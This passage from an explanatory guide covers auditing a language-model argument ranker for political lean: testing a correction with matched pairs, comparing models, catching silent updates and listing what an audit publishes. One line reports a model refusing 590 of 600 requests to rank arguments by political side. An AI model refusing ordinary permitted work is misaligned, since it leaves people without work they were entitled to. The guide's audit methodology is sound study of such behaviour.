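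Openness makes it easier for writers to adapt their arguments to the ranker. El Malki and colleagues cite research showing that transparency can encourage people to game a system. Publishing a standard of fairness such as "equal attention for both sides" helps writers little. The exact prompt is more useful to them, but outsiders need it to repeat the audit. A reasonable compromise is to publish the prompt and keep some test arguments secret.

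### Testing the correction

A ranker that orders arguments at random would pass most tests of balance, so the auditor also has to check that the corrected ranker still places good arguments above weak ones. Priest did this by editing the facts of each complaint, making some stronger and some weaker, and comparing the model's response before and after the correction. In a ranking of arguments about zoos, the auditor could remove the evidence from one argument and check whether it still falls in the ranking.

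The same matched pairs should go through the old and new versions. Suppose the old ranker picked the argument "for" in 118 of 200 pairs and the corrected one picks it in 104. If 22 pairs switched from "for" to "against" and 8 switched the other way, the lean fell by

14 / 200 ± 1.96 × √(30 − 14² / 200) / 200 = 7.0 ± 5.3 points

So the correction probably worked, but the new figure of 52% doesn't prove that the ranker is now neutral, because its interval runs from about 45% to 59%. Both intervals would be wider if several pairs shared a question.

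A correction tested on one model may fail on another. In the YouTube study, the plain matching prompt promoted conspiratorial and extremist videos on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 but not on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also refused 590 of 600 requests to rank by political side. In *Judging the Judges*, combining reasoning, a marking scheme and order swapping raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points but made no significant difference to GPT-4o. The auditor should repeat the whole test after any change of model, prompt, retriever or stance labeller.

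Between known changes to the ranker, rerunning a small fixed set of texts is enough to catch unannounced model updates. When Priest sent identical texts to GPT-4o-mini again, 97% of its decisions matched the earlier ones. An auditor needs a match rate like this from a period without updates to tell an update from ordinary noise.

### What to publish

Other people should be able to repeat an audit and to disagree with it. This is what a published audit of the zoo ranker would disclose:

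| Item | What to disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | The target for each side, the tolerance, the reason for choosing it, and the verdict under at least one other standard |
| Questions | The full list, why each counts as contested, and how the doubtful ones affect the result |
| Pool | Where and when the arguments came from, what the auditor removed, and the share of each side before and after retrieval |
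| Prompts | The exact text of every wording, including any correction |
| Model | The name, version, settings and dates of the runs |
| Labels and ratings | Who judged stance and quality, how far they agreed, and the error rates of any automatic labeller for each side |
| Results | Figures for every question as well as the average, with ties, reversals and refusals |
| Margins of error | The interval, the number of questions and runs, and the method of resampling |
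| Correction | Results before and after, including whether the ranker still prefers better arguments |

The auditor should also mark which tests were planned in advance, as Priest does for each finding. With dozens of questions, several wordings and a choice of metrics, someone who tries enough combinations will find some that make the ranker look fair and others that make it look biased.
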